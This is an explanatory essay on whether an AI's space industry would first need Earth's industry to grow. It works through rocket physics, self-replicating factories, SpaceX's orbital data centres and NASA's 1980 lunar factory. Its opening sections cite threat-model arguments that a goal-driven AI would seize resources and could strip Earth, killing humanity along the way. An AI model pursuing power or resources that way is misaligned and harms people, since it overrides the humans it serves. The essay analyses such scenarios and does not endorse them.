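# Whether industry in space must first be built up from industry on Earth

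## The question, and the physics and arithmetic it rests on

Discussions of the risks from advanced artificial intelligence often focus on an AI that is far more capable than humanity, pursues its own goals and has no particular concern for people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) asks, in nearly these words, why such an AI, if it wanted resources, would not leave us alone and mine the asteroids. The question is reasonable because almost all the matter and sunlight in the solar system is beyond Earth, and machines need neither air nor a mild climate.

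Some people think the answer is obvious. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, predicts that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back", since they will have a whole universe to expand into. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar prediction in a speech covered in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, arguing that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Elon University quotes a prediction by the writer Charles Platt that robots seeking cheap energy and raw materials would relocate some of their operations to space, where no pollution or safety rules apply. Platt's word "relocating" implies that the operations already exist on Earth, so the usual reply is that everything sent to space has to be made here and launched.

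An AI with almost any large goal might want matter and energy, because matter can be made into computers, machines, spacecraft or defences, and all of them need energy to run. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model in which an agent generally takes resources when doing so yields more than it uses up, unless its goals give it a specific reason to hold back. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither informal arguments of this kind nor the theorems are strong enough to support the conclusion that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence. If he is right, an AI may never want unlimited resources. Where an AI that did want them would go to get them is a separate question, which depends mostly on physics and arithmetic.

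### What "bootstrapped from Earth" can mean

Bootstrapping an industry means starting small and using the industry's own output to expand it. When people say that industry in space must be bootstrapped from Earth, they can mean at least three things, with very different consequences for people on Earth.

The first-seed claim is that the first machines in space must be made on Earth. A seed is the first set of machines sent to a place, from which an industry there grows. The claim is hard to deny, since no factories exist anywhere else. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model of space travel, the agent likewise has no influence over certain regions until it has obtained and spent the resources needed to reach them. But the first-seed claim implies little about the Earth's future, because a seed might be only a few rocket loads, and existing factories might be able to make it.

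The supply claim is that industry in space needs continuing deliveries from Earth's existing industry. If that is true, an AI has a reason to keep some mines, factories and launch sites running while deliveries continue, but no reason yet to build many more.

The expansion claim is that Earth's industry must grow greatly before industry in space can take off. Of the three claims, this is the one that fits people's fear of a planet covered with factories and power plants, because growth on that scale could take the land and pollute the air and water that people depend on.

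A weaker version of the claim is that expanding on Earth first is merely faster. An AI could then still go to space early, but this would take longer, so its choice would depend on how much the delay mattered to it. In *We Colonize The Sun First*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) expects nearby resources to be used first even if this isn't strictly necessary, because economic activity gains a great deal from being close to other economic activity. He expects it to stay concentrated on and around Earth until energy and materials here run short.

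*Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that even an AI content with a few solar systems would probably kill humanity in passing, because its efforts "still all begin on Earth" and the most straightforward way to acquire those solar systems is to extract the Earth's resources until the planet is uninhabitable. The premise that the AI's efforts begin on Earth is the first-seed claim. It does not follow that the AI would use up the Earth's resources, which is close to the expansion claim, or at least to its weaker version. A beginning on Earth could take anything from a hundred tonnes of machinery to the whole crust. To know which, we need to know how large a seed has to be, how fast it grows and what it goes on needing from Earth.

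Each of the seven cases below, from data centres in orbit to the dismantling of Mercury, tests these claims. The answers depend on what it takes to leave a planet, the arithmetic of doubling, and the share of its own parts that a distant industry can make.

### The gravity well

A gravity well is the energy barrier a load must overcome to leave a planet or moon. Its depth follows from the escape velocity, the speed an object needs at the surface to coast away and never fall back. The University of Oregon's *Escape Velocity* gives about 11.2 km/s for Earth, ignoring air resistance, and about 2.4 km/s for the Moon.

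One kilogram moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of v²/2. At Earth's escape velocity, that is about 63 megajoules, or 17 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a two-kilowatt kettle for almost nine hours. At the Moon's escape velocity of 2.38 km/s, it is about 2.8 megajoules, or 0.8 kilowatt-hours. Escaping Earth's gravity therefore takes about 22 times as much energy per kilogram as escaping the Moon's.

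Seventeen kilowatt-hours is a small amount of energy. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, so a square metre of solar panel in orbit, at 20% efficiency, would collect 17 kilowatt-hours in less than three days. The energy needed would not by itself limit what a large industry could lift.

Rockets make it expensive to reach space. A rocket carries its own propellant and burns most of it to lift the rest, which is why launch prices reflect the cost of the vehicle far more than the cost of the energy. Low Earth orbit is only a few hundred kilometres up. In Smithsonian Magazine's *The Tyranny and Power of Rocket Travel*, an astronaut says it is remote because of the energy a crew must expend on the way up and shed on the way down, not because of the distance.

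Engineers measure a journey by its delta-v (Δv), the change of speed a spacecraft must produce to get from one place to another. The rocket equation, as the FAA's *Rockets and Launch Vehicles* states it, connects delta-v with propellant:

Δv = C × ln(m_initial / m_final)

Here C is the effective exhaust velocity, the speed at which the propellant leaves the engine; m_initial and m_final are the vehicle's mass before and after it fires the engine; and ln is the natural logarithm. Rearranging the equation gives the ratio of fuelled to empty mass as e raised to the power Δv/C. The ratio grows exponentially with delta-v, so doubling the delta-v squares the ratio.

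Getting from the ground to low Earth orbit takes about 9.4 km/s. Orbital speed accounts for 7.8 km/s of this, and gravity and air resistance during the ascent account for most of the rest. CosmosCalc's *The Equation That Defines All Space Travel* lists a vacuum efficiency for Raptor, the engine of SpaceX's Starship, that corresponds to an exhaust velocity of 3.73 km/s. Dividing 9.4 by 3.73 gives 2.52, and e to the power 2.52 is about 12.4, so each kilogram that reaches orbit requires about 12.4 kilograms on the launch pad, of which 11.4 are propellant. Leaving the Moon altogether takes 2.4 km/s. With the same engine, the exponent is 0.64 and the ratio of starting mass to final mass is only 1.9.

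The choice of engine changes the numbers a good deal. The FAA chapter gives 3 km/s as a high exhaust velocity for chemical rockets like the Space Shuttle's, but this is low for modern engines. The Shuttle's own hydrogen-burning main engine reached about 4.44 km/s.

| Journey | Delta-v (km/s) | Mass ratio at 3.0 km/s exhaust | At 3.73 km/s | At 4.44 km/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's surface to low Earth orbit | 9.4 | 23 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
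| Moon's surface to escape from the Moon | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Earth's surface to the Moon's surface | 15.3 | 164 | 61 | 31 |

The "empty" mass includes tanks and engines as well as cargo, so the cargo shares of rockets leaving Earth and the Moon differ more than the ratios suggest. With the Raptor figure, a rocket leaving Earth has about 8% of its lift-off mass left when the propellant is gone, and one leaving the Moon has about 52%. If tanks and engines make up 5% of the lift-off mass, that leaves 3% for cargo from Earth and 47% from the Moon. Real launchers can carry a larger share by dropping empty stages on the way, but the share stays small. By CosmosCalc's figures, the Saturn V, the rocket of the Apollo programme, burned about 2,600 tonnes of propellant to send 45 tonnes, about 1.5% of its launch mass, towards the Moon.

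An industry on the Moon might export goods without rockets. Because the Moon has no air, a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that launches loads from the surface, could supply the 2.4 km/s using only electricity. On Earth, a load leaving the ground at such speeds would immediately hit the thickest part of the atmosphere.

All this favours industry in space once it exists, but the same physics makes it harder to start, because the seed has to be launched from Earth. Landing on the Moon takes about 5.9 km/s more than reaching low Earth orbit, and part of that is for braking, since the Moon has no air to slow a spacecraft down. With Raptor's exhaust velocity, each kilogram that lands, including tanks and engines, requires 61 kilograms at lift-off, as the last row of the table shows. Anyone planning such an industry therefore wants the seed to be as light as possible and as much as possible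 of what comes later to be made on site.

### Growth by doubling

A light seed can still lead to a large industry if its machines make more machines. The quantity that matters is the doubling time, the time an industry needs to build as much productive equipment as it already has. If the doubling time stays constant, the number of doublings needed to reach a given size is

n = log₂(target / seed)

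and the time needed is n multiplied by the doubling time.

An industry that starts with a seed of 10 tonnes and doubles in mass every year would reach 10,240 tonnes in ten years, because ten doublings multiply its mass by 1,024. It would weigh 20 tonnes after the first year, 40 after the second and 320 after the fifth. Halfway through the ten years, it would therefore be at about 3% of its final mass. In the tenth year it would grow from 5,120 tonnes to 10,240, adding as much as the original seed and the nine earlier doublings combined.

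Sending a first shipment of 100 tonnes instead of 10 saves only log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings, whether the target is ten thousand tonnes or ten billion. Halving the doubling time, by contrast, halves the whole wait. Estimates of how soon an industry in space could become large therefore depend much more on the assumed doubling time than on the mass of the first shipment. The doubling time is also harder to estimate, because nobody has built a factory that copies itself.

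The same formula applies to growth on Earth, but that growth has a limit. Hanson expects continued exponential growth to exhaust the Earth eventually, and to run out of energy long before raw materials, because an economy can recycle materials but not energy. At recent growth rates, Hanson puts this at least several centuries away. An economy growing 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, or roughly thirteen times in three centuries. An automated economy that doubled every year would grow as much in thirteen years, so it could reach the limit quickly. An AI planning for such growth would have to think about leaving the Earth early on.

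### Closure

The doubling formula assumes that the industry can make all of its own parts and materials, which a young industry in space almost certainly could not do. The share it can make, usually measured by mass, is called closure. The rest are imported parts, which must keep coming from Earth. Computer chips are the standard example.

Even an industry with 95% closure will need large imports if it keeps doubling, because imports double with the industry as long as closure stays the same. Consider an industry on the Moon that starts at 100 tonnes, doubles every year and makes 95% of its equipment by mass. In the first year it builds 100 tonnes of new equipment and needs 5 tonnes from Earth. In the tenth year it builds 51,200 tonnes and needs 2,560. If each launch sent 45 tonnes towards the Moon, as the Saturn V did, one rocket would cover the first year's imports, but the tenth year's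 would take 57, not counting the propellant needed to land. Imports over the whole decade come to 5,115 tonnes, 51 times the mass of the seed.

If Earth can deliver no more than 100 tonnes a year, and each imported tonne allows 20 tonnes of new equipment, as it does at 95% closure, the industry can add at most 2,000 tonnes annually. It reaches that ceiling in its sixth year and grows linearly from then on. Raising closure to 99% allows five times as much new equipment per imported tonne, but in an industry that doubles every year this postpones the ceiling by only log₂(5) doublings, a little over two years. The industry would still need imports after it stopped growing, because worn-out parts need replacing. If a tenth of the equipment wore out every year, an industry of 102,400 tonnes with 95% closure would need about 512 tonnes from Earth annually to maintain its size.

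Measuring closure by mass can also make an industry look more self-sufficient than it is. Chips weigh very little, so a factory might make 99.9% of its own mass and still be unable to produce a single working robot without deliveries. Light parts are cheap to launch, but they often need the longest chain of specialised suppliers, and those suppliers are on Earth.

Incomplete closure could thus turn the supply claim into the expansion claim. At first the imports are a small part of what Earth's factories already produce, so existing industry can provide them. How long this lasts depends on how many of the missing parts Earth makes now and how many rockets it can launch. After that, industry in space can keep doubling at the same pace only if Earth builds more factories and launchers to serve it, or if the industry in space learns to make more of the missing parts itself.

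## Data centres in orbit and the cost of launch

Several companies already plan to put data centres into orbit to use the sunlight there, and their plans are the closest thing to a real test of the three claims. An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a fleet of satellites, that carries AI chips, runs them on solar power and sends the results to the ground. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* reports that the startup Starcloud, Google and the rocket company Blue Origin all have such projects. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has applied to launch a million of these satellites.

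### Why put computers in orbit

A satellite orbiting above the boundary between day and night stays in sunlight almost all the time. A solar panel in such an orbit can receive up to eight times as much solar energy a year as one on the ground at middle latitudes, according to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Project Suncatcher. A panel in orbit also needs no large batteries for the night, no land and no grid connection.

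The wait for a grid connection may currently be the strongest reason to put data centres in orbit. According to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*, a large new data centre in the United States or Europe waits five to eight years to be connected. On the web page for its planned network, *STARMIND*, SpaceX calls orbit the fastest way to scale, given how hard it has become to find electrical power on Earth. Much of this advantage is administrative, since permits, objections from neighbours and queues for the grid delay builders on the ground. An AI able to ignore these obstacles would have less reason than SpaceX to build in orbit.

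SpaceX's first design, AI1, is 70 metres across. It supplies its chips with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, and delivers 70 kilowatts per tonne of satellite. Quartz (2026) gives the output of its solar panels as 250 watts per square metre, so it needs 600 square metres of panels to produce 150 kilowatts. A modern rack of AI chips on the ground draws about 120 kilowatts, so one satellite is roughly equal to one rack.

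On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator of satellite communications, authorised SpaceX's million-satellite network. Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that SpaceX must have the first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and complete the network by November 2040. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) adds two intermediate deadlines, a tenth of the satellites by 2035 and half by November 2038, but reports that the authorisation does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch all million. About 14,000 satellites were active when the company applied, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX plans to launch one million satellites*.

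### Heat, radiation and repairs

Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate all of it. The power that a surface radiates follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = A × σ × T⁴

Here A is the radiating area, T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, about 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. The computer scientist Kees van Berkel applies the law to satellites in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), using 370 kelvin (97 °C), the operating temperature that Musk gives for AI chips. At that temperature each square metre radiates about 1.06 kilowatts, so 120 kilowatts needs about 113 square metres. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Unveiled Their First ‘AI Satellite’* (2026) puts AI1's radiator at 110 square metres, which is consistent with this calculation if the chips run that hot. At 27 °C the radiator would have to be 2.3 times as large.

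Radiation seems manageable for some kinds of work. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google put one of the company's AI chips in a proton beam to imitate radiation in orbit. They expect a shielded chip to absorb a radiation dose of about 750 rad over a five-year mission. The memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad, and no chip failed permanently at doses up to 15,000 rad. But particles also flip bits, and some flips corrupt a result without being detected. The researchers measured about one such silent error per 17 rad, or roughly nine per chip per year at the expected dose.

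Nine errors a year hardly matter on a chip used to answer separate questions. But training a large model ties many chips together in one calculation for months, and among 100,000 chips a silent error would occur about every 36 seconds. The Google team leaves the effect on training, and how well countermeasures would work, to further study.

Training also needs very fast connections between the chips. Van Berkel compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites joined by lasers like those on SpaceX's current Starlink internet satellites, and found that the slower links would cut training performance by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Google proposes to fly its satellites only 100 to 200 metres apart, so that much faster lasers can connect them. Van Berkel thinks even this would still be worse than a network on the ground, and that expecting competitive training in orbit within ten years looks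 optimistic. Running finished models looks much more promising, since a single satellite could serve its own users.

When a chip fails on the ground, a technician replaces it. In orbit, the simplest solution is to launch each satellite with spare chips, which add mass, and to discard the whole satellite when it wears out. Both Google and van Berkel assume that a satellite lasts about five years.

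### Starship and the price of a kilogram

Launch prices have long kept large solar projects out of space. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the current price to low Earth orbit at $3,600 per kilogram, based on SpaceX's partly reusable Falcon 9 rocket. Their threshold is $200 per kilogram, which SpaceX and others often cite as the price below which launch could stop being the limiting cost of very ambitious projects. They think the price could fall that far by about 2035.

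One argument that launch prices will fall relies on a learning curve. SpaceX's prices have fallen about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. The starting point is the Falcon Heavy rocket, at $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tonnes launched, and the price must fall by a factor of nine, to $200. At that rate, this would take just under ten doublings, or about 370,000 tonnes. With 200 tonnes per flight, the larger capacity that Google assumes for Starship, launching that much in ten years would take about 180 flights a year.

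The result depends heavily on the starting point, as the paper acknowledges. SpaceX has launched about 7,400 tonnes since 2023, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If the same curve started at $1,800 and 7,400 tonnes, it would not reach $200 until SpaceX had launched almost seven million tonnes. A price of $200 by 2035 therefore requires a much better rocket rather than slow improvement of the present ones.

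Starship is supposed to be that rocket. Google's second estimate derives its likely costs from the published specifications of a future version. Launches would cost SpaceX about $460 per kilogram if it threw the rocket away after every flight. The cost would fall to about $60 if every part flew ten times, and to at most $15, including about $8 for propellant, at SpaceX's target of a hundred flights per part. These are costs to SpaceX, and customers would pay more. Space Insider's figures for SpaceX's long-term target are $1,600 to launch a chip with its 16 kilograms of supporting hardware, or about $100 per kilogram.

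Starship has reached orbit twice. It consists of a booster, which drops away a few minutes after lift-off, and an upper stage called the ship, which flies on to orbit. The first 13 test flights were deliberately suborbital. On Flight 14, on 28 September 2026, one of the ship's six engines shut down during the ascent, but the ship still reached orbit and released 26 Starlink satellites. SpaceX then ended the mission early, after less than two orbits, and brought the ship down in the Pacific, where it toppled over and exploded (Foust 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*).

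Flight 15 lifted off on 13 November and released another 26 satellites. The next day, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught a returning ship for the first time, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had also hoped to catch the booster, but lost it in the Gulf of Mexico. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026) reports the company's explanation that low fuel cut short the engine burn that should have brought the booster back.

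*SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026) reports that SpaceX had recovered three Starship boosters of an earlier version and flown two of them again. It has not recovered a booster of the current version, and no ship has flown twice. Before these flights, Musk aimed to refly both stages by early 2027 and achieve rapid reuse later that year. The prices of $15 and $60 depend on this step, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

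The gap in tonnage is even wider than the gap in price. If the 7,400 tonnes cover the period from the start of 2023 to the spring of 2026, SpaceX has launched about 2,300 tonnes a year, which by its own count was more than 80% of the mass sent to orbit worldwide. Musk talks of launching a million tonnes of AI satellites a year, and eventually ten times as much. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, a million tonnes would add 100 gigawatts of computing each year. Tunguz, a venture investor who analysed the filing, gives Starship's intended load as 100 tonnes when both stages are reused. At that load, a million tonnes a year would take 27 flights a day, and ten million would take one flight about every five minutes.

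### One gigawatt, worked through

A large AI data centre on the ground draws about a gigawatt, or a million kilowatts. At AI1's 70 kilowatts per tonne, a gigawatt of computing power in orbit would weigh about 14,300 tonnes, almost twice what SpaceX has launched since 2023. At 120 kilowatts per satellite, it would take about 8,300 satellites. The mass could be higher, because SpaceX does not specify whether the 70 kilowatts per tonne is average or peak output. If it is peak output, a gigawatt of average computing power would weigh about 17,900 tonnes. Musk's more hopeful 100 kilowatts per tonne would lower the mass to 10,000 tonnes, the figure van Berkel uses.

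Starship would need 143 flights to launch 14,300 tonnes at 100 tonnes per flight. On each of its two orbital flights it carried 26 satellites of roughly two tonnes each, or 52 tonnes in all, and with loads of that size it would need 275 flights. A Falcon 9 launch costs $67 million, or $3,600 per kilogram, which implies a load of 18.6 tonnes and about 770 flights. SpaceX had completed 620 orbital launches in total when it filed for its listing.

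| Launch cost per kilogram | Basis | To launch one gigawatt | Per kilowatt per year, over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,600 | Falcon 9 price now | $51 billion | $10,300 |
| $200 | Google's threshold | $2.9 billion | $570 |
| $100 | SpaceX's long-term target | $1.4 billion | $290 |
| $15 | Google's estimate of SpaceX's cost with 100 flights per part | $0.2 billion | $43 |

Google estimates that American data centres pay roughly $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year for electricity. Launch alone now costs at least three times as much as the electricity it would replace. At $200 per kilogram, launch would cost the same as the lowest power bills on the ground, not counting the cost of the solar panels, radiators and satellite frames.

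Builders on Earth could also use solar power without a grid connection. If a ground panel averages a fifth of its rated output, a steady gigawatt takes five gigawatts of panels, or perhaps six to allow for losses and dull days, plus 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the hours without enough sun. At round prices of $1 per watt of installed panel and $200 per kilowatt-hour of battery, the plant would cost about $9 billion, or $460 per kilowatt per year before interest if it lasted 20 years. An orbital fleet would need launching four times in those 20 years, which would cost a total of $206 billion at today's launch price or $11 billion at Google's threshold of $200 per kilogram. Even at that threshold, launch would cost slightly more than the entire ground plant, although the plant would need another source of power for long spells of bad weather.

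Data centres in orbit could still be cheaper than those on the ground, because they replace more than the power plant. Van Berkel estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground costs $35–60 billion to build, including $26–40 billion for electrical equipment, cooling, land and construction. Spread over 8,300 satellites, those facilities cost $3–5 million per satellite. A satellite that cost less than that to build and launch, excluding its chips, would be cheaper than the facilities it replaced, though the facilities would probably last longer. At $3,600 per kilogram, launch alone costs over $6 million per satellite. At $200 per kilogram, it costs about $340,000, which leaves most of the budget for building the satellite. Competing with data centres on the ground therefore requires cheap, mass-produced satellites as well as cheap rockets.

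SpaceX has been more cautious with investors than Musk has been in public. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Musk called data centres in space "a no-brainer" and predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two to three years. In April, Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported that the company had warned in its filing that its plans for orbital computing and industry in space involve unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability". American law requires companies to disclose risks, and disclosure protects them from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that SpaceX expects to fail. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* lists a more specific risk first, that any failure or delay in developing Starship at scale would delay or limit the company's plans, including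 orbital computing.

### What Earth would have to keep making

An orbital data centre manufactures nothing, so its closure is zero, and adding more satellites to a fleet does not help to produce the next one. SpaceX plans to build the satellites in a factory in Bastrop, Texas, and many of the chips in a new plant that it will share with Tesla. The supply claim is entirely true of this route, because computing in orbit can grow only as fast as factories and launch sites on Earth allow.

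This dependence is permanent because the satellites last only five years. If SpaceX launched nothing but AI satellites at its recent rate of 2,300 tonnes a year, the fleet would level off at 11,500 tonnes, or about 0.8 gigawatts, because every later launch would only replace satellites that had worn out. The million-satellite network would weigh about 1.7 million tonnes and provide 120 gigawatts. Replacing a fifth of it each year would take 343,000 tonnes, about 150 times the recent rate, or more than nine Starship flights a day for as long as the network existed.

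The dead satellites would also burn up in the atmosphere on re-entry. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of re-entering satellites a year left enough aluminium oxide to change temperatures in the upper atmosphere by about 1.5 °C. The full network would return 34 times that mass. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that the Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, and the American Astronomical Society raised concerns about re-entry, collisions and interference with telescopes.

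This need not amount to the expansion claim, because an industry can grow by a large factor from a small base without covering the planet. The launch industry would have to grow enormously, and so would the chip industry, since the forecasts van Berkel cites put the world's new data centres for AI training and for running models in 2030 each well below 100 gigawatts a year. But even ten million tonnes of satellites a year is only about half a per cent of the mass of steel the world makes. Google's estimate of $8 of propellant per kilogram launched is enough to buy about 26 kilograms of oxygen and methane, so launching ten million tonnes would use about 2% of the world's natural gas.

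At Musk's 100 kilowatts per tonne and with a five-year life, that rate of launch would keep five terawatts of computing running in orbit, more than the world's present average use of electricity. Supplying as much power from the ground, with panels that are 20% efficient and receive an eighth of the sunlight available in orbit, would take about 150,000 square kilometres of panels, an area the size of Bangladesh. Putting the computing in orbit would spare that land, but the mines, chip plants and launch sites would still need land. An AI could get a few terawatts this way with heavy industry on Earth but without paving over the planet. To get thousands of times more by launching finished satellites, it would need the expansion of industry on Earth that people fear.

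One reply is that nobody has to launch the whole industry. Today's rockets could launch a seed of machinery, which could then build the rest. Low Earth orbit has no ore, so the machines would have to go on to the Moon or an asteroid. With Raptor's exhaust velocity, landing one kilogram on the Moon takes about 4.9 kilograms in low orbit. A shipment of 100 tonnes of machinery, plus another 100 tonnes for the landers' tanks and engines, would therefore come to about 970 tonnes in low orbit. SpaceX launches that much in about five months, and at today's price it would cost $3.5 billion, at most a tenth of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground.

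The reply is right about tonnage. If 100 tonnes of machines could grow into an industry, existing factories could build them and existing rockets could launch them without any expansion of industry on Earth, and it would hardly matter whether Starship's launch cost ever fell to $200 per kilogram. But the satellites that SpaceX and Google propose are unsuited to this purpose, and nobody yet knows how to build 100 tonnes of machines that could turn lunar soil into more machines.

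## NASA's 1980 design for a lunar factory that copies itself

In the summer of 1980, a team of engineers and academics spent ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara trying to design a self-copying lunar factory for NASA. It was to weigh 100 tonnes, land on the Moon and build another 100 tonnes of machines from lunar soil. The team drew on a mathematician's work on machines that reproduce and a physicist's plans for industry in space. NASA published the design in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982).

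### Von Neumann's machine and O'Neill's plans

The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine with a tape of instructions, surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the one the tape calls for and throws it back if it isn't. It joins the right parts together until it has built a duplicate of itself, then copies the tape into the duplicate and switches it on. The machine uses the tape twice, first as instructions to follow and then as a text to copy. This answers critics who had objected that a machine containing a full description of itself would also need a description of the description, and so on without end. Unlike von Neumann's machine, which finds its parts ready-made, a factory on the Moon would have to make them from soil.

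The physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed an industry, run by people, that would use lunar material. As Woodcock (1982) summarised the plan in *Space Settlements and Extraterrestrial Resources*, a mining base on the Moon would use a mass driver to launch material to factories in space, which would turn it into large structures such as solar power satellites. In 1977 O'Neill and colleagues assumed that starting this industry would take about 3,000 tonnes of equipment from Earth, according to Freitas and Merkle (2004) in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Criswell, in *The Initial Lunar Supply Base*, put the lunar part at under 1,000 tonnes, with 25 people to set it up and ten to maintain it.

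O'Neill hoped to reach a "takeoff point", after which the industry would grow using sunlight and lunar material. In a 1978 article, reprinted in the Space Studies Institute's *SSI Update* (1995), he counted on 60 Space Shuttle flights a year. These flights could deliver 1,300 tonnes a year to lunar orbit if an electric engine used the Shuttle's empty fuel tanks, ground to powder, as propellant. The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year.

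Later workshops at O'Neill's institute reduced the starting mass by having the industry copy more of itself. Maryniak reports in *First Steps to Lunar Manufacturing* that, in the plan they favoured, about 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon and another 100 in space would reproduce 95% of their mass in 90 days. Computers and the precision parts of machine tools would still come from Earth. In a 1990 passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, O'Neill argued that only the heavy, repetitive parts are worth making in space, because complex parts are light and so cheap to launch.

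### The seed

The NASA team wanted a factory that could run without people and, if possible, without imported parts. The team assumed that the seed, the equipment first sent to the Moon, would weigh 100 tonnes. Four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and much smaller machines might not have worked. For example, the seed has two chemical plants of 1.25 tonnes each, and the smallest practical plant of that type weighs about a tonne. The team also assumed that the factory would take one year to copy itself, then estimated how much machinery it would take to produce 100 tonnes of new equipment in that time.

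After landing, robots would put up a small solar array, set out radio beacons for navigation and level the ground. Five paving robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs, and the other machines would assemble the factory on it. Unpacking would take one year, and the factory would then be a disc 120 metres across.

Mining robots would then dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disc and carry it to the chemical plants, where an electric field would sort the powdered minerals in a liquid. Hydrofluoric acid would help separate them into silicon and metals such as iron, aluminium and titanium. Furnaces and moulds in the fabrication section would turn the metals and molten basalt into parts, and lasers would cut the parts to size. Assembly robots would fit the parts together, and mobile robots would install the new machines at the rim, so the disc would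 grow outwards. A central computer, partly buried to protect it from radiation, would coordinate the work.

| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication of parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly, storage and transport | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
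| Total | 63.1–145.6 |

The total excludes another three tonnes that the team listed for making electronics. The team called all these figures crude estimates, and the range is widest for chemical processing, which is essential to the factory.

A canopy of solar cells, three or four metres above the floor, would power the factory. The team estimated that the factory would need 1.7 megawatts, with a range of 0.47 to 11.5. The canopy would cover about 11,300 square metres and, at 15% efficiency, produce about 2.3 megawatts in full sunlight, enough to meet the 1.7-megawatt estimate. Running at 1.7 megawatts for a year, the factory would use about 150 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of new machinery, roughly ten times the energy needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium on Earth.

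### Twenty years of growth

The team counted two calendar years for each "working year", presumably because the factory would run on sunlight and any place on the Moon is dark about half the time. The first working year goes into setting up the seed. If each factory then builds one copy of itself per working year, the time T needed to reach N factories is

T = 1 + log₂ N

and together they make 100 × N tonnes a year.

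Growth is faster if all the factories work on the same copy. Ten factories working together need only about a tenth of a year to build the next one, which can then start helping at once. The team's formula for this case is

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

and the number of factories grows about 2.7 times per working year instead of doubling.

| Calendar years after landing | Working years | Output if each factory builds its own copy (tonnes per working year) | Output if factories cooperate |
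|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 20 | 10 | 51,200 | 1,236,700 |
| 22 | 11 | 102,400 | 3,361,700 |
| 36 | 18 | 13,107,200 | 3,686,551,700 |

The team wrote that output could reach about a million tonnes a year "in just 10 years". This assumes that the factories cooperate, and it counts 10 working years, which equal 20 calendar years. With simple doubling, output after 20 calendar years would be 51,200 tonnes a year, about a twentieth as much.

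The team's own figures leave the doubling time uncertain. If the factory makes 100 tonnes per working year, it would need 0.63 to 1.46 working years to reproduce itself, depending on where its mass falls in the team's range. Ten doublings would then take 13 to 29 calendar years, assuming that the machines work as planned and no time is lost to repairs.

The factories would also run out of room. A factory surrounded by its own copies has no free ground to dig or build on, so growth would slow from exponential to quadratic unless transport routes kept the inner factories supplied. The Moon has room for about three billion seeds, and exponential growth would reach that number after 31 or 32 doublings.

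### What the factory could make for itself

The team divided closure into three kinds. Matter closure means the factory can obtain and shape all the materials and parts it is made of. Energy closure means it can generate enough power, in the right form, to build its copy. Information closure means it can control the whole process without outside help.

Energy looks like the easiest of the three, provided that the factory can make solar cells. For matter, the first step was to check whether lunar soil contains the right elements in sufficient quantities. The team calculated an extraction ratio for each element n, the number of kilograms of soil the factory must process to get enough of it for one kilogram of product:

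Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the product, Iₙ is its share of the soil and Eₙ is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 93%. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil in the Moon's dark plains. If machines were 1% copper, the factory would have to process about 750 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of machinery. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the same soil, so replacing the copper with aluminium reduces the figure to 0.16 kilograms. The design therefore uses aluminium wire, insulated with spun basalt.

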